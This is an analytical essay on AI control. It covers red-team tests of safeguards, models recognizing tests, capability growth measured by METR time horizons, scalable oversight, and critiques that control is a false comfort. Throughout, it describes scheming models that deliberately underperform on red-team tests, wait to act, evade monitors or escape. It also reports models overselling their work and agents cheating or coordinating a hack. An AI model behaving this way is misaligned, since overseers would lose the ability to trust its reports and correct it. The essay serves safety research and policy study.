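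In published tests, control protocols have generally reduced but not eliminated the harm a red team can do, with some loss of usefulness. How reassuring these results are depends on what the model was doing during the test.

A model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, which a target missile cannot do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

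Recognition does the most damage to tests of whether a model is inclined to misbehave, in which developers give it a chance to misbehave and see whether it does. A scheming model that recognizes the test will behave well. Suppose a model behaves well in all 300 trials but recognizes 90 percent of them as tests. Only the other 30 provide evidence about its behavior in real use, so the upper limit on its rate of misbehavior rises from 1 percent to about 10 percent. If it recognizes 99 percent, only three trials count, and the limit is 63 percent. Developers do not know which trials the model recognized, so they cannot do this calculation with confidence.

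Developers can check a test of this kind by giving it to models they have deliberately trained to be misaligned. The standard alignment tests that Pistillo and colleagues discuss failed that check. A test that aligned and misaligned models are equally likely to pass provides no evidence about whether a model is aligned. If a developer thought there was a 10 percent chance that its model was scheming, its estimate should still be 10 percent after the model passes.

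In a test of the safeguards, by contrast, the developer tells the red team to attack. The model does not have to be fooled into misbehaving, so it matters less whether it knows the situation is artificial. This is one of the strongest arguments for AI control, because a developer who cannot find out what a model's goals are may still be able to find out what it could do if it tried.

It is difficult to get a scheming model to try when it acts as the red team, because it has a reason to lose. A weak attack would persuade the developer to trust weak safeguards. If North Korea supplied the targets for American missile defense flight tests, it would likewise have a reason to make them easy to intercept. A successful attack by the model reveals a real weakness, but a failed one could mean either that the safeguards were good or that the model held back, and running more trials does not help the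 developer tell which.

Developers can partly address this by having people and other models attack the same safeguards, so that the result does not depend on one model's effort. A model that developers have good reason to trust will not deliberately underperform, but trusted models are often weak. The opponents most likely to make an honest effort may therefore be less capable than the adversary. Only the untrusted model itself is sure to be capable enough, and it may hold back during the test.

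A weaker red team can make up some of the difference with information and practice. Its members can study the safeguards in detail, see which attacks worked and try again. A deployed copy of a model would normally have much less information and might have only one chance before the developer withdrew it. NRC inspectors give their mock attackers a similar advantage by showing them the guards' plans. A developer could reasonably argue that a skilled team with these advantages is at least as dangerous as a somewhat more capable model without them.

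Nobody knows how large a gap in ability such advantages can cover. A developer could try to estimate it by looking back at old tests. If a red team declared certain safeguards sound in January and a more capable one broke them in June, the developer would learn how much the earlier team had missed. Repeating this comparison over several generations of models would at least show whether red teams tend to miss a little or a lot. It would not show what the latest team has missed, and the developer has to rely on that team until a better one comes along.

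Making tests resemble real work also helps, even if the imitation is imperfect. If a scheming model cannot tell the two apart, it must either misbehave in both, and risk exposure, or behave well in both. If one opportunity in ten is secretly a test, a model that misbehaves on ten opportunities has a 65 percent chance of doing so in at least one test. The benefit shrinks if the model can wait for an opportunity it is nearly sure is real. The most dangerous opportunities may also be the hardest to imitate, because they involve access or decisions that a developer would not want to put at risk for a test.

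Developers also have an interest in passing their own tests. A company that tests its own safeguards is in much the same position as a nuclear plant that will run its own exercises after 2028. The company chooses the red team, decides how long it may work, and can dismiss a loss as an artifact of the test. It may also be about to release a product. The results would be easier to trust if outsiders chose the attacks and the company had to publish the ones that succeeded. In the 1990s exercises, an independent team beat nearly half the plants, and the industry first responded by asking the NRC to shut the program down.

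## How quickly AI models can outgrow the assumed limit

A red-team result holds only for the model and safeguards tested. AI developers release stronger models every few months, so even a sound result goes out of date. How soon depends on how fast the models improve and whether the people and systems monitoring them improve too.

### New tactics and greater means

An adversary can become more dangerous through adaptation or growth. It adapts by finding better tactics for using what it already has, as Iran did when it changed the size and timing of its salvos. It grows by acquiring more to use, such as more missiles or, for an AI model, more ability.

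A claim that a defense holds against a class of adversaries already covers adaptation, because it assumes each adversary uses its best attack. If new tactics beat the defense, the claim was wrong from the start and the red team missed something. Growth in capability moves the adversary outside the class, so the claim may have been right when the designers made it. A better red team helps against adaptation, but the defender also needs a margin for growth and a way to tell when that margin has run out.

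AI models become more dangerous mostly when a developer trains a more capable successor. A deployed model's tactics change little from week to week, because its parameters usually stay fixed and its copies rarely learn from one another. It can still adapt somewhat by trying several approaches within one long task. Training can also produce adaptation, because developers who penalize only the misbehavior they catch may favor the kinds they miss.

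A model can also become more capable without getting better at predicting text. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for succeeding at tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A developer who judged the danger from pretraining alone would have considered the two models equally dangerous.

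### METR's measurements in November 2026

METR measures AI capability by time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

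METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave a doubling time of seven months for the time horizons of models released since 2019, with a possible speedup to four months in 2024. If the doubling time is now four months, a developer who scheduled safety reviews by the seven-month figure would be waiting almost twice as long between reviews as intended.

Measurement has become harder because models can do most of the tasks that METR's staff know how to score. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the organization had estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test included only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The top of the confidence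 interval is about 12 times the bottom, and at the current pace models take about 13 months to improve that much.

Forecasts are no steadier. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, then raised the guess to more than 100 hours seven weeks later. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the original guess, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

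Cotra also wonders whether time horizon will remain a useful measure. People can usually divide a month of programming into shorter pieces, so a team of AI agents that can each do 80 hours of work might make progress on a project of almost any length. A longer time horizon would then be a poor guide to what the agents could do together.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every assumption tested, but that the time horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is partly reassuring because a margin is a ratio, so an error that doubles the measured time horizons of both an old model and a new one leaves the ratio between them correct. But luck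 on a handful of long tasks affects one model at a time, so it does not cancel out.

### The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November OpenAI published a different record of its progress, the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a sample of its own code. Pretraining loss is a model's error in predicting text it has not seen, measured before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times as fast.

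METR puts the change at four to ten times, depending on how one draws the trend, but two broad indexes of capability show no matching break, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Three METR researchers suggest that this mismatch may arise because models also differ in how much they gain from writing at greater length while working on a problem, so test scores can rise while the loss hardly moves.

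The jump may also have been a one-time catch-up. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining and then applied two years of research at once. The data fit this account fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the graph's shape is a measurement artifact. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code was small.

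The bigger problem for anyone setting a bound is that nobody can tell from a model's loss how dangerous it is. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, as saying that no one predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning altogether. The record is good evidence that OpenAI's base models are improving quickly again, but it can't show when one of them would defeat a particular safeguard.

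### How long a margin lasts

Suppose a developer has good reason to think that its safeguards would hold against a model with four times the time horizon of the one it uses now. If time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the margin lasts for

months = doubling time × log₂(margin)

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a fourfold margin lasts two doublings, or about seven months, and a tenfold margin lasts about 12. The developer also needs time to check the safeguards again. During a four-month review, models improve by a factor of 2^(4/3.6), or about 2.2, which leaves about three of the fourfold margin's seven months.

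| Doubling time | Fourfold margin lasts | Tenfold margin lasts | Growth during a four-month review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's long-run figure in 2025) | 14 months | 23 months | 1.5 times |
| 3.6 months (METR in November 2026) | 7 months | 12 months | 2.2 times |
| 1.8 months (if the pace doubled again) | 3.6 months | 6 months | 4.7 times |

At the fastest pace in the table, models would outgrow the fourfold margin before the review was finished. A slower institution would need a far larger margin. American nuclear plants took about three years to complete their response to the September 11 attacks, and at METR's current rate models would improve by a factor of about a thousand in that time.

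The pace could double again. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, its central finding was that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The doubling time of 3.6 months may already reflect much of this speedup.

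AI progress could speed up further if AI takes over AI research entirely. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects progress to become two to three times faster in that case, but is less sure that it would keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments might slow the research.

The formula treats growth as smooth, but models improve in steps. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. Those estimates are rough, but two steps of that size would use up a fourfold margin. The steps have one advantage for the defender, which is that the developer trains the models, so it knows when a stronger one is coming and can test the safeguards before putting that model to work.

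### Why the real margin may be longer or shorter

Time horizon does not measure the ability to subvert safeguards, and a model's abilities grow unevenly. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had recently sped up on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth. Those fields suit reinforcement learning well because computers can check answers automatically.

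Models' judgment has improved less than their technical skill. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A scheming model would often need judgment as well as technical skill, to guess what its overseers know and what would make them suspicious. If an attack needs both, the margin could last well beyond seven months because judgment is improving more slowly. But programming skill may be enough to exploit a purely technical weakness in a safeguard.

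Critics also doubt that time horizons describe real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark estimates of the length of task that models complete 80 percent of the time with data from inside two AI companies. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

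If getting around safeguards is more like messy office work than like a benchmark, today's models may be further below the assumed limit than their time horizons imply. This is somewhat reassuring, but less than it first appears, because a scheming model might need to succeed only once, while an employer wants work that is right nearly every time. A model's unreliability protects the developer mainly when someone notices the failed attempts.

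Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The irregularity lies mostly between 2 and 30 minutes, so it matters less for today's models. But nobody has shown that a fourfold margin at 27 hours gives the same protection as one at 100 hours.

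### Gradual and sudden failure

A model that passes the bound will not necessarily defeat the safeguards at once. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a contest and rate the two sides as if they were chess players:

chance the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((adversary's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

An overseer wins 91 percent of the time with a lead of 400 rating points, 76 percent with a lead of 200, 50 percent at equal ratings, and 9 percent when it is 400 points behind. Because the win rate falls gradually, a developer who ran the same red-team test on each new model might see 2 percent of attempts succeed, then 4, then 7, and could tighten the safeguards or delay a release before the rate became intolerable.

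When a single successful attempt does irreversible harm, even a gradual decline in safeguards can raise the risk abruptly. Suppose safeguards stop 99.9 percent of attempts by one generation of models, 99 percent by the next, and 95 percent by the third. If the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping 100 in a row falls from 90 percent to 37 percent and then to less than 1 percent. Someone tracking only the share of attempts stopped might not see the danger until it was too late.

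If safeguards failed suddenly, their record would be perfect until a model first got past them. This could happen because some abilities have a threshold. Engels and colleagues assume that a player needs a minimum of general ability before its skill at a given game begins to rise. Below that minimum, tests of successive models would show no trend for the developer to extrapolate. Safeguards could also fail suddenly if a new idea defeated several layers of them at once.

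A scheming model's strategy could also make gradual growth look sudden. If it waits to act until it is nearly sure to succeed, its ability may rise steadily for a year while its behavior stays the same. Red-team tests meant to reveal the rising ability won't do so if the model deliberately underperforms in them.

A developer therefore shouldn't count on a warning. Slowly falling catch rates are a useful signal, but steady rates are consistent with either a large margin or a threshold that the next model will cross.

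Safeguards can also fail when a model's abilities haven't grown. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that models under test had reached real outside systems because a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. The models' abilities were well within the assumed limit, and a larger margin between the two would not have prevented the failure.

### If the overseers improve too

Some researchers think an untrusted model's absolute ability matters less than the gap between its ability and its overseer's. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model worked on a second task alongside its assigned one while another model monitored it. How often the monitor detected the second task depended on the relative strength of the two models. If that holds generally, the assumed limit can rise each year, provided overseers improve as fast as the models they oversee.

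Suppose the best trusted model is always about as capable as the best untrusted model was seven months earlier. At METR's current rate, the untrusted model's time horizon would then stay at about four times the trusted model's. The safeguards' margin would therefore not run out, whereas it does if they aren't updated. But if the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the same lag would produce a gap of about sixteen times. To keep the gap at four, developers would have to establish trust in new models twice as fast.

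There is some evidence that overseers can improve. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) found that people who could consult an unreliable AI model did better on difficult questions than either the model or people alone. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people working with Opus 4.6, an older model, achieved in eight. The task was to make a program run faster, so the result shows that better models help people do research but only suggests that they would help people supervise.

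Engels and colleagues also studied overseeing stronger models in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, and once people have reason to trust the stronger model, it oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so if each of three stages succeeds 90 percent of the time, all three succeed only 73 percent of the time.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" estimates how often weaker AI models would successfully oversee stronger ones in four games. A gap of 400 points in general ability means that people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven. At that gap, the estimated success rates were 13.5 percent in a party game about finding a hidden traitor, 51.7 percent in a debate before a judge, 10.0 percent in a search for deliberate flaws in code, and 9.4 percent in a role-played attempt by an AI to escape. The debate figure is less impressive than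 it looks, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The games were simple and the models were from early 2025, but the results suggest that a gap can easily become too wide for oversight to be reliable.

The main objection to a rising bound is that developers often trust an overseer because it is weak. To keep the gap constant for a year at the current rate of progress, they would have to trust an overseer with ten times the time horizon of today's. Overseers would soon be as capable as models that developers had recently considered dangerous. Developers would then need evidence about the overseers' goals, which the control approach was meant to make unnecessary. A scheming overseer could be worse than none, because people would be relying on it.

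Supporters can answer that an older model is easier to trust than a new one because people have had months to study it and can examine a long record of its work. This advantage shrinks if faster growth leaves less time for study. Human reviewers also improve more slowly than models that double in ability every 3.6 months.

Keeping the gap in general ability constant may not be enough, because overseers and adversaries can benefit from added ability at different rates. Overseers gained more than adversaries in three of the four games that Engels and colleagues studied, but adversaries gained more in the fourth, a search for flaws in code.

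Suppose an overseer begins with a 400-point lead in such a game, and each generation of models adds 200 points of general ability to both sides. If each of those points adds one point to the overseer's skill and 1.5 to the adversary's, the lead shrinks by 100 points per generation. Over four generations, the overseer's chance of winning falls from 91 percent to 85, 76, 64 and then 50, although the gap in general ability stays the same.

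The evidence that code works this way is modest. Stronger adversaries did better mainly because they made fewer mistakes, and the flaws they planted were no harder to spot. More capable overseers may not notice more either. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) reports no detectable link across nine models between capability and what they missed as monitors, though a sample that small could reveal only a large effect.

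A developer who relies on a rising bound therefore has to test the current overseers against the current models for each kind of harm, and repeat the tests when either changes. If testing takes four months and new models arrive every two or three months, the results will usually apply to a model the developer has already replaced.

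## The argument that a bounded defense is a false comfort

If AI models keep outgrowing their safeguards, it is reasonable to ask whether such safeguards are worth building. Critics of AI control have argued that they are not, and some worry that they could do harm by reassuring people who ought to be alarmed. The full argument has four premises:

1. Most of the danger comes from models beyond the bound.
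2. Safeguards that work inside the bound will not work beyond it.
3. Having the safeguards makes people readier to build models beyond the bound, or hides warnings that would have stopped them.
4. The effort would do more good elsewhere.

Of these claims, only the one about readiness and warnings would, if true, make control a false comfort. Someone who rejected it but accepted the others should think that control is a poor use of talent, but not that it is dangerous.

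The best-known version of the argument is a 2025 essay by John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, who argues mainly that control is a poor use of effort. The claim that safety measures can make things worse comes more from philosophers and critics of missile defense.

### Two stages of danger

Wentworth's model has two stages. In the first, companies build models of roughly human ability that are useful enough to transform research. In the second, they build superintelligence, which Wentworth expects to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless people have already solved some hard technical problems. Let p1 be the chance that a scheming model causes a catastrophe in the first stage, and p2 the chance of a catastrophe in the second stage if the world gets that far. Then

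survival = (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

Wentworth considers 2 to 20 percent a sensible range for p1. The table starts from 10 percent and shows the chance of survival for two values of p2.

| | p2 = 50% | p2 = 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (p1 = 10%) | 45% | 0.9% |
| First risk removed (p1 = 0) | 50% | 1% |
| Odds of surviving the second stage doubled (p1 still 10%) | 60% | 1.8% |

Perfect control would save the world in one case out of twenty if p2 is 50 percent, which is an enormous benefit, but in only one case out of a thousand if p2 is 99 percent. For either value, doubling the odds of surviving the second stage would do more good than eliminating the first risk, though nobody knows what doubling them would take.

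Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, called the essay a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but it did not convince him that control should get less than about 20 percent of AI safety research effort. He thinks it is robustly good to stop early schemers from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale, though he acknowledged that he had not justified a number in detail. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that the two had identified where they disagreed but had not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming in early models to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

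The table also holds p2 fixed, though many supporters think control is valuable mainly because it could lower p2. Suppose controlled models did safety research that lowered p2 from 99 to 90 percent. If the first risk were also removed, the chance of survival would rise from 0.9 to 10 percent, and nearly all of the gain would come from the lower p2. The value of control therefore depends heavily on whether early models can do that research.

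### Research that looks right and is wrong

Wentworth thinks the most typical route to disaster involves no scheming. A company asks an early model to work out how to make superintelligence safe, and the model produces plausible but wrong research, which Wentworth calls "slop". Nobody can test the answer on a real superintelligence without taking the risk the research was meant to remove. The company thinks it has a solution, builds a far stronger model, and discovers the error too late.

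This could happen in several ways. The model might flatter the researchers by arguing that their favorite ideas will work. The researchers might ask it to attack its own proposal and get a persuasive defense with a fatal gap. They might examine the model and correctly conclude that it is not scheming, but that would not be evidence that its answer was right.

A model could be brilliant at mathematics and still do bad safety research, because training rewards whatever evaluators approve of. A model wins approval by being right when evaluators can check its answers, but when they can't, their judgments have predictable biases, and work that appeals to those biases can score higher than better work.

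Some of the evidence for this comes from a supporter of control. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult projects. The models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. Their ability to make work look good seemed to be improving faster than their ability to do good work. Asking another copy of the model to review the work helped, but the reviewer sometimes believed false claims of success in the first copy's write-up. Attempts that involved cheating could look better than those that didn't, even when they accomplished less.

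Greenblatt doesn't think the models were sabotaging anything on purpose. His evidence is mostly his own experience with tasks that were harder and less supervised than those most people give AI, and stronger models have since replaced the two he used. He gave a 70 percent chance that this particular behavior would be greatly reduced within a year. But he thought something like it would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work may be almost as hard as doing it. Much of the research needed to make superintelligence safe is probably of that kind.

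Shlegeris counts getting useful research out of a scheming model as part of control. He treats slop from a model that isn't scheming as a separate problem, which he also wants people to work on, and argues that slop would be much harder to deal with if the models were scheming too. This is a good reason to work on both problems, but it doesn't answer Wentworth's main point, because a company could control its models perfectly and still follow their bad advice.

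### What supporters of control concede

Supporters agree that control will fail against models far beyond the bound. Past some point, the people and weaker models overseeing a stronger model can no longer keep up with it. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* states that control "won't work for arbitrarily powerful AIs". In Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, Phuong, Jenner and colleagues (2026) expect control to become infeasible for vastly superintelligent AI. They see it as a second line of defense for models at or moderately above human level, not as a permanent strategy.

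The case for control therefore depends on the order in which models acquire certain abilities. Redwood Research expects models to become very dangerous, and useful enough to reduce the risk from later AI, before they become uncontrollable. It argues that the most valuable work, such as safety research and finding security holes, does not require abilities far beyond any human's, while getting past careful safeguards probably does, for example in hacking or persuasion. Redwood Research admits that the claim about safeguards is hard to justify briefly, because it comes from thinking through many separate cases.

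Even inside the bound, control would not reduce p1 to zero. If tests put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1 percent, Redwood Research thinks the true figure is probably 5 to 20 percent, because the tests may be flawed. If there were an even chance that the model was scheming, p1 would be between 2.5 and 10 percent.

A developer can reach the limit of a bounded defense in three ways. It may be unable to find safeguards that pass its tests. It may stop trusting the tests because its models have become too good at planning or at hiding what they can do. Or it may keep trusting tests that no longer work. Some supporters expect a careful developer to run out of safeguards or lose faith in its tests before the tests mislead it. A careless developer could pass the limit with a record of good results.

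Lessons from early models might still help with later ones, even if the safeguards themselves did not. Wentworth doubts this, because small changes in how AI works can make a method useless. For example, future models might reason by producing something like the records of an entire simulated society. People could read only a tiny fraction of those records and would struggle to understand even that.

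But a defense can be worth having even if everyone knows it will eventually fail, as RSA was while cryptographers prepared its replacement.

### The bridge to safer models

Supporters of control hope to use the time it gives them in a similar way. Phuong and colleagues hope that control will make it safe to use the next generations of models for alignment research and for building AI that people can trust. On this view, control only has to last until there are trustworthy models.

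Redwood Research gives a rough idea of how long the bridge would have to last. Suppose people working without AI would need 30 years to finish the necessary research. If a controllable model made them 30 times as fast, and preparing the safeguards took three months, they would need 15 months in all. A model that made them 3,000 times as fast would cut the research to about four days, but they would still need the three months of preparation, so using this far more dangerous model would save only about a year.

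The same essay's guess is that if companies develop AI as fast as possible, the first uncontrollable model may arrive only six months to a year after the first controllable model that is useful enough. That gap would be three to nine months too short. The numbers are illustrative, but the shortfall is why Redwood Research asks companies to hold off on building uncontrollable AI. It thinks a delay of several years is plausible, though that also depends on competitors and governments.

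The bridge also fails if AI speeds up work on dangerous models as much as it speeds up safety research. Suppose that, without AI's help, safety research would take 30 years and an uncontrollable model ten. If AI makes both thirty times as fast, they will take one year and four months respectively, so safety research still finishes too late. To finish first, it needs

speedup of safety research ÷ speedup of work on stronger models > 30 ÷ 10

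AI would have to help safety research more than three times as much, or developers would have to hold back their other work.

When a critic raised this problem, Shlegeris replied that the same objection counts against almost anything that gives AI developers more options during this period, though he said that didn't make the objection wrong. He still thinks it's a good bet to find ways to get more use out of AI for a given amount of risk.

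Control may help safety research more than it helps other AI research. Work on making models more capable usually has clear measures of success, so people would soon notice if a scheming model did it badly. Sabotage of safety research can be harder to notice. If most sabotage would target safety research, preventing it would mostly help safety. But a scheming model might also want to slow the development of stronger AI, since a successor with different goals could threaten it.

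Slop has the opposite effect. In Redwood Research's account of misaligned behavior, Greenblatt estimates that overselling currently hurts safety work only modestly more than capabilities work. He expects the gap to grow because companies will first fix the problems that matter most commercially.

So far, AI has done well at safety research that people can score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) found that AI agents outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude agents trying to fix ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and flattery, closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between a model's initial score and a perfect one. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On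 deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for human researchers' proposals, though the humans could not revise theirs after seeing results.

In another test, a weaker Claude model worked for 60 hours on an early version of a stronger one, from before most of its alignment training. It closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. This is close to what the bridge requires, because each generation would have to help make the next one safe. But the agents worked only on failures that existing benchmarks could measure, and Anthropic notes that other failures may be too rare or too new to have benchmarks. A monitor also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of the agents' work. These results do little to answer Wentworth's concern, because it is about research that has no reliable score.

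There is less evidence about whether AI is speeding up safety research more than the development of stronger models. Claude now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, but that figure does not separate the two. Pistillo and colleagues point out that companies release such numbers voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own measures. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built a mathematical model of the race between oversight and capability, and its researchers knew of no earlier attempt to quantify it.

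Control eventually stops working, and people must then hand the work over to AI they can trust. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which Greenblatt published in February 2026, describes what this would take. The AIs must not be scheming, and they must do good work on confusing problems where nobody can check the answers. They must also make wise decisions, such as when to slow down, and pass these qualities on to their successors.

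Greenblatt is fairly confident that a good enough first generation of AIs could keep improving later ones, though he calls the situation unclear. If the first handover goes well, he thinks the AIs would have perhaps a 90 percent chance of managing the risks, given about a month's lead over rivals. But he warns that a rushed handover poses "huge risks". By the time of the handover, the developer must also have good evidence about the AIs' goals, which it didn't need while it relied on control.

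### Whether safeguards breed overconfidence

A limited safeguard does harm only if people respond to it badly, for example by taking risks they would otherwise avoid or missing a warning they would otherwise have heeded.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, compare AI safety measures to chalk for a rock climber who is certain to fall. She asks for chalk at four feet up, where a fall would break a few bones. With chalk she will climb higher and the fall may kill her, so it would be wrong to give her any. They argue that safety measures work the same way if a failure is certain, failures get worse as AI grows more powerful, and the measures delay the first failure. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

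Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies and think all of them face serious difficulties. An optimist denies that failure is certain, because safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Others would accept that a failure is coming and try to limit the damage. A third group considers the wider consequences of the first failure, such as what people would learn from it. Against the optimist, Cappelen and colleagues argue that safety depends on fallible people and machines, yet would have to become nearly perfect as the possible harm grew.

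The value of a bounded defense depends largely on how people would react to an early failure. Suppose a failure now would kill 10,000 people and one in two years would kill a million, and suppose safeguards can prevent only the first. If people would carry on after the early disaster, the later one would happen anyway, and preventing the first would save 10,000 lives. But if there were more than a 1 percent chance that the early disaster would make people stop in time to avoid the later one, preventing it would increase the expected number of deaths.

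That calculation leaves out what people learn when safeguards work. Redwood Research counts catching a model in the act as a success because it would make the problem obvious and a shutdown far more likely. In the example, if people were as likely to stop after a caught attempt as after a disaster, the safeguards would save the 10,000 lives and do no harm. They would do harm only if a disaster were more than one percentage point more likely than a caught attempt to make people stop. That may well be true, since a disaster is more frightening than a foiled attempt. But the case for safeguards is stronger if people use the extra two years to make the later failure less likely, as the bridge argument assumes.

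An incident can serve as a warning without killing thousands of people, and developers' safeguards have not hidden all such incidents. In August 2026, investigators from METR and Redwood Research published a report on how OpenAI agents had coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Control could also make people readier to use dangerous models. Redwood Research itself writes that a company might be right to deploy a model it knows to be catastrophically misaligned, if control measures are in place and the consequences of doing nothing would be very bad. Without control, few people would defend that choice. If scheming made models unreliable at work, companies would also have a financial reason to solve the problem before building stronger ones. Control might remove that reason by making the models profitable again without solving the problem.

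Critics of missile defense have made a similar charge against President Trump. In October 2017, he said that American interceptors could knock out a missile "97 percent of the time" and that two would be sure to do it. In War on the Rocks' *Deadly Overconfidence* (2017), Vipin Narang and Ankit Panda pointed out that the interceptors had hit their targets in only 10 of 18 tests. At that rate, two interceptors would stop a missile only about 81 percent of the time, even if their misses were independent. They suspected that Trump had heard the success rate for a salvo of four, about 96 percent, and mistaken it for that of a single interceptor.

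They feared that this mistake could tempt Trump to attack first, expecting American weapons to destroy most of North Korea's missiles on the ground and interceptors to stop the few that remained. North Korea, fearing such an attack, would have a reason to fire all its missiles before losing them. Even with no decoys, 44 interceptors fired at eleven missiles would have had only about a 66 percent chance of stopping them all. Wright (2022), in *The Role of Missile Defense in North-East Asia*, similarly concluded that defenses in the region might blunt some North Korean attacks, but that others could still reach their targets.

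Trump's remark is good evidence that a leader overestimated the defense, but not that overconfidence changed a decision, because the United States did not attack North Korea, and Trump met its leader, Kim Jong Un, the following June. But one crisis that ended without a war can't show that there was no danger.

There is even less evidence in AI, where no well-documented case exists of a company building a stronger model because it trusted its control measures. Companies were racing to build stronger models before control became a research field. Pistillo and colleagues say AI research is increasingly delegated to AI because of competition and the pursuit of strategic advantage. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input, which gives a company a strong reason to remove people from the process whether or not it feels safe. If competition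 would produce the same models anyway, the comfort that control provides adds little to the risk. That comfort could still change a close decision, such as whether to delay a release, and outsiders would rarely learn that it had.

### Where else the effort could go

Wentworth's two-stage model can be used to compare control with other research. If the chance of failing the first stage (p1) is 10 percent, eliminating that risk multiplies the overall chance of survival by 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.11. Other research would do as much good if it raised the chance of surviving the second stage by one ninth, for example from 50 to 55.6 percent or from 1 to 1.11 percent. If control only halved p1, the other research would need to achieve about half as much.

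A high p2 therefore does not determine which problem researchers should work on. Someone who puts p2 at 99 percent because few people have tried to solve the problem may think that more effort could easily raise the 1 percent chance by a ninth. Someone who thinks the problem is almost impossible may expect that more effort would achieve nothing, and would then do better to work on control, even though the gain would be small.

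Supporters' main argument for control is that it is feasible. Redwood Research argued that companies could implement it without any fundamental breakthrough, and that over the following eight years it was a much more tractable way to reduce the risk from scheming models than alignment was. It guessed that control might take 10 percent of a company's resources by the time AI had doubled the company's speed. But showing that control is feasible does not address slop, which Wentworth considers the greater danger.

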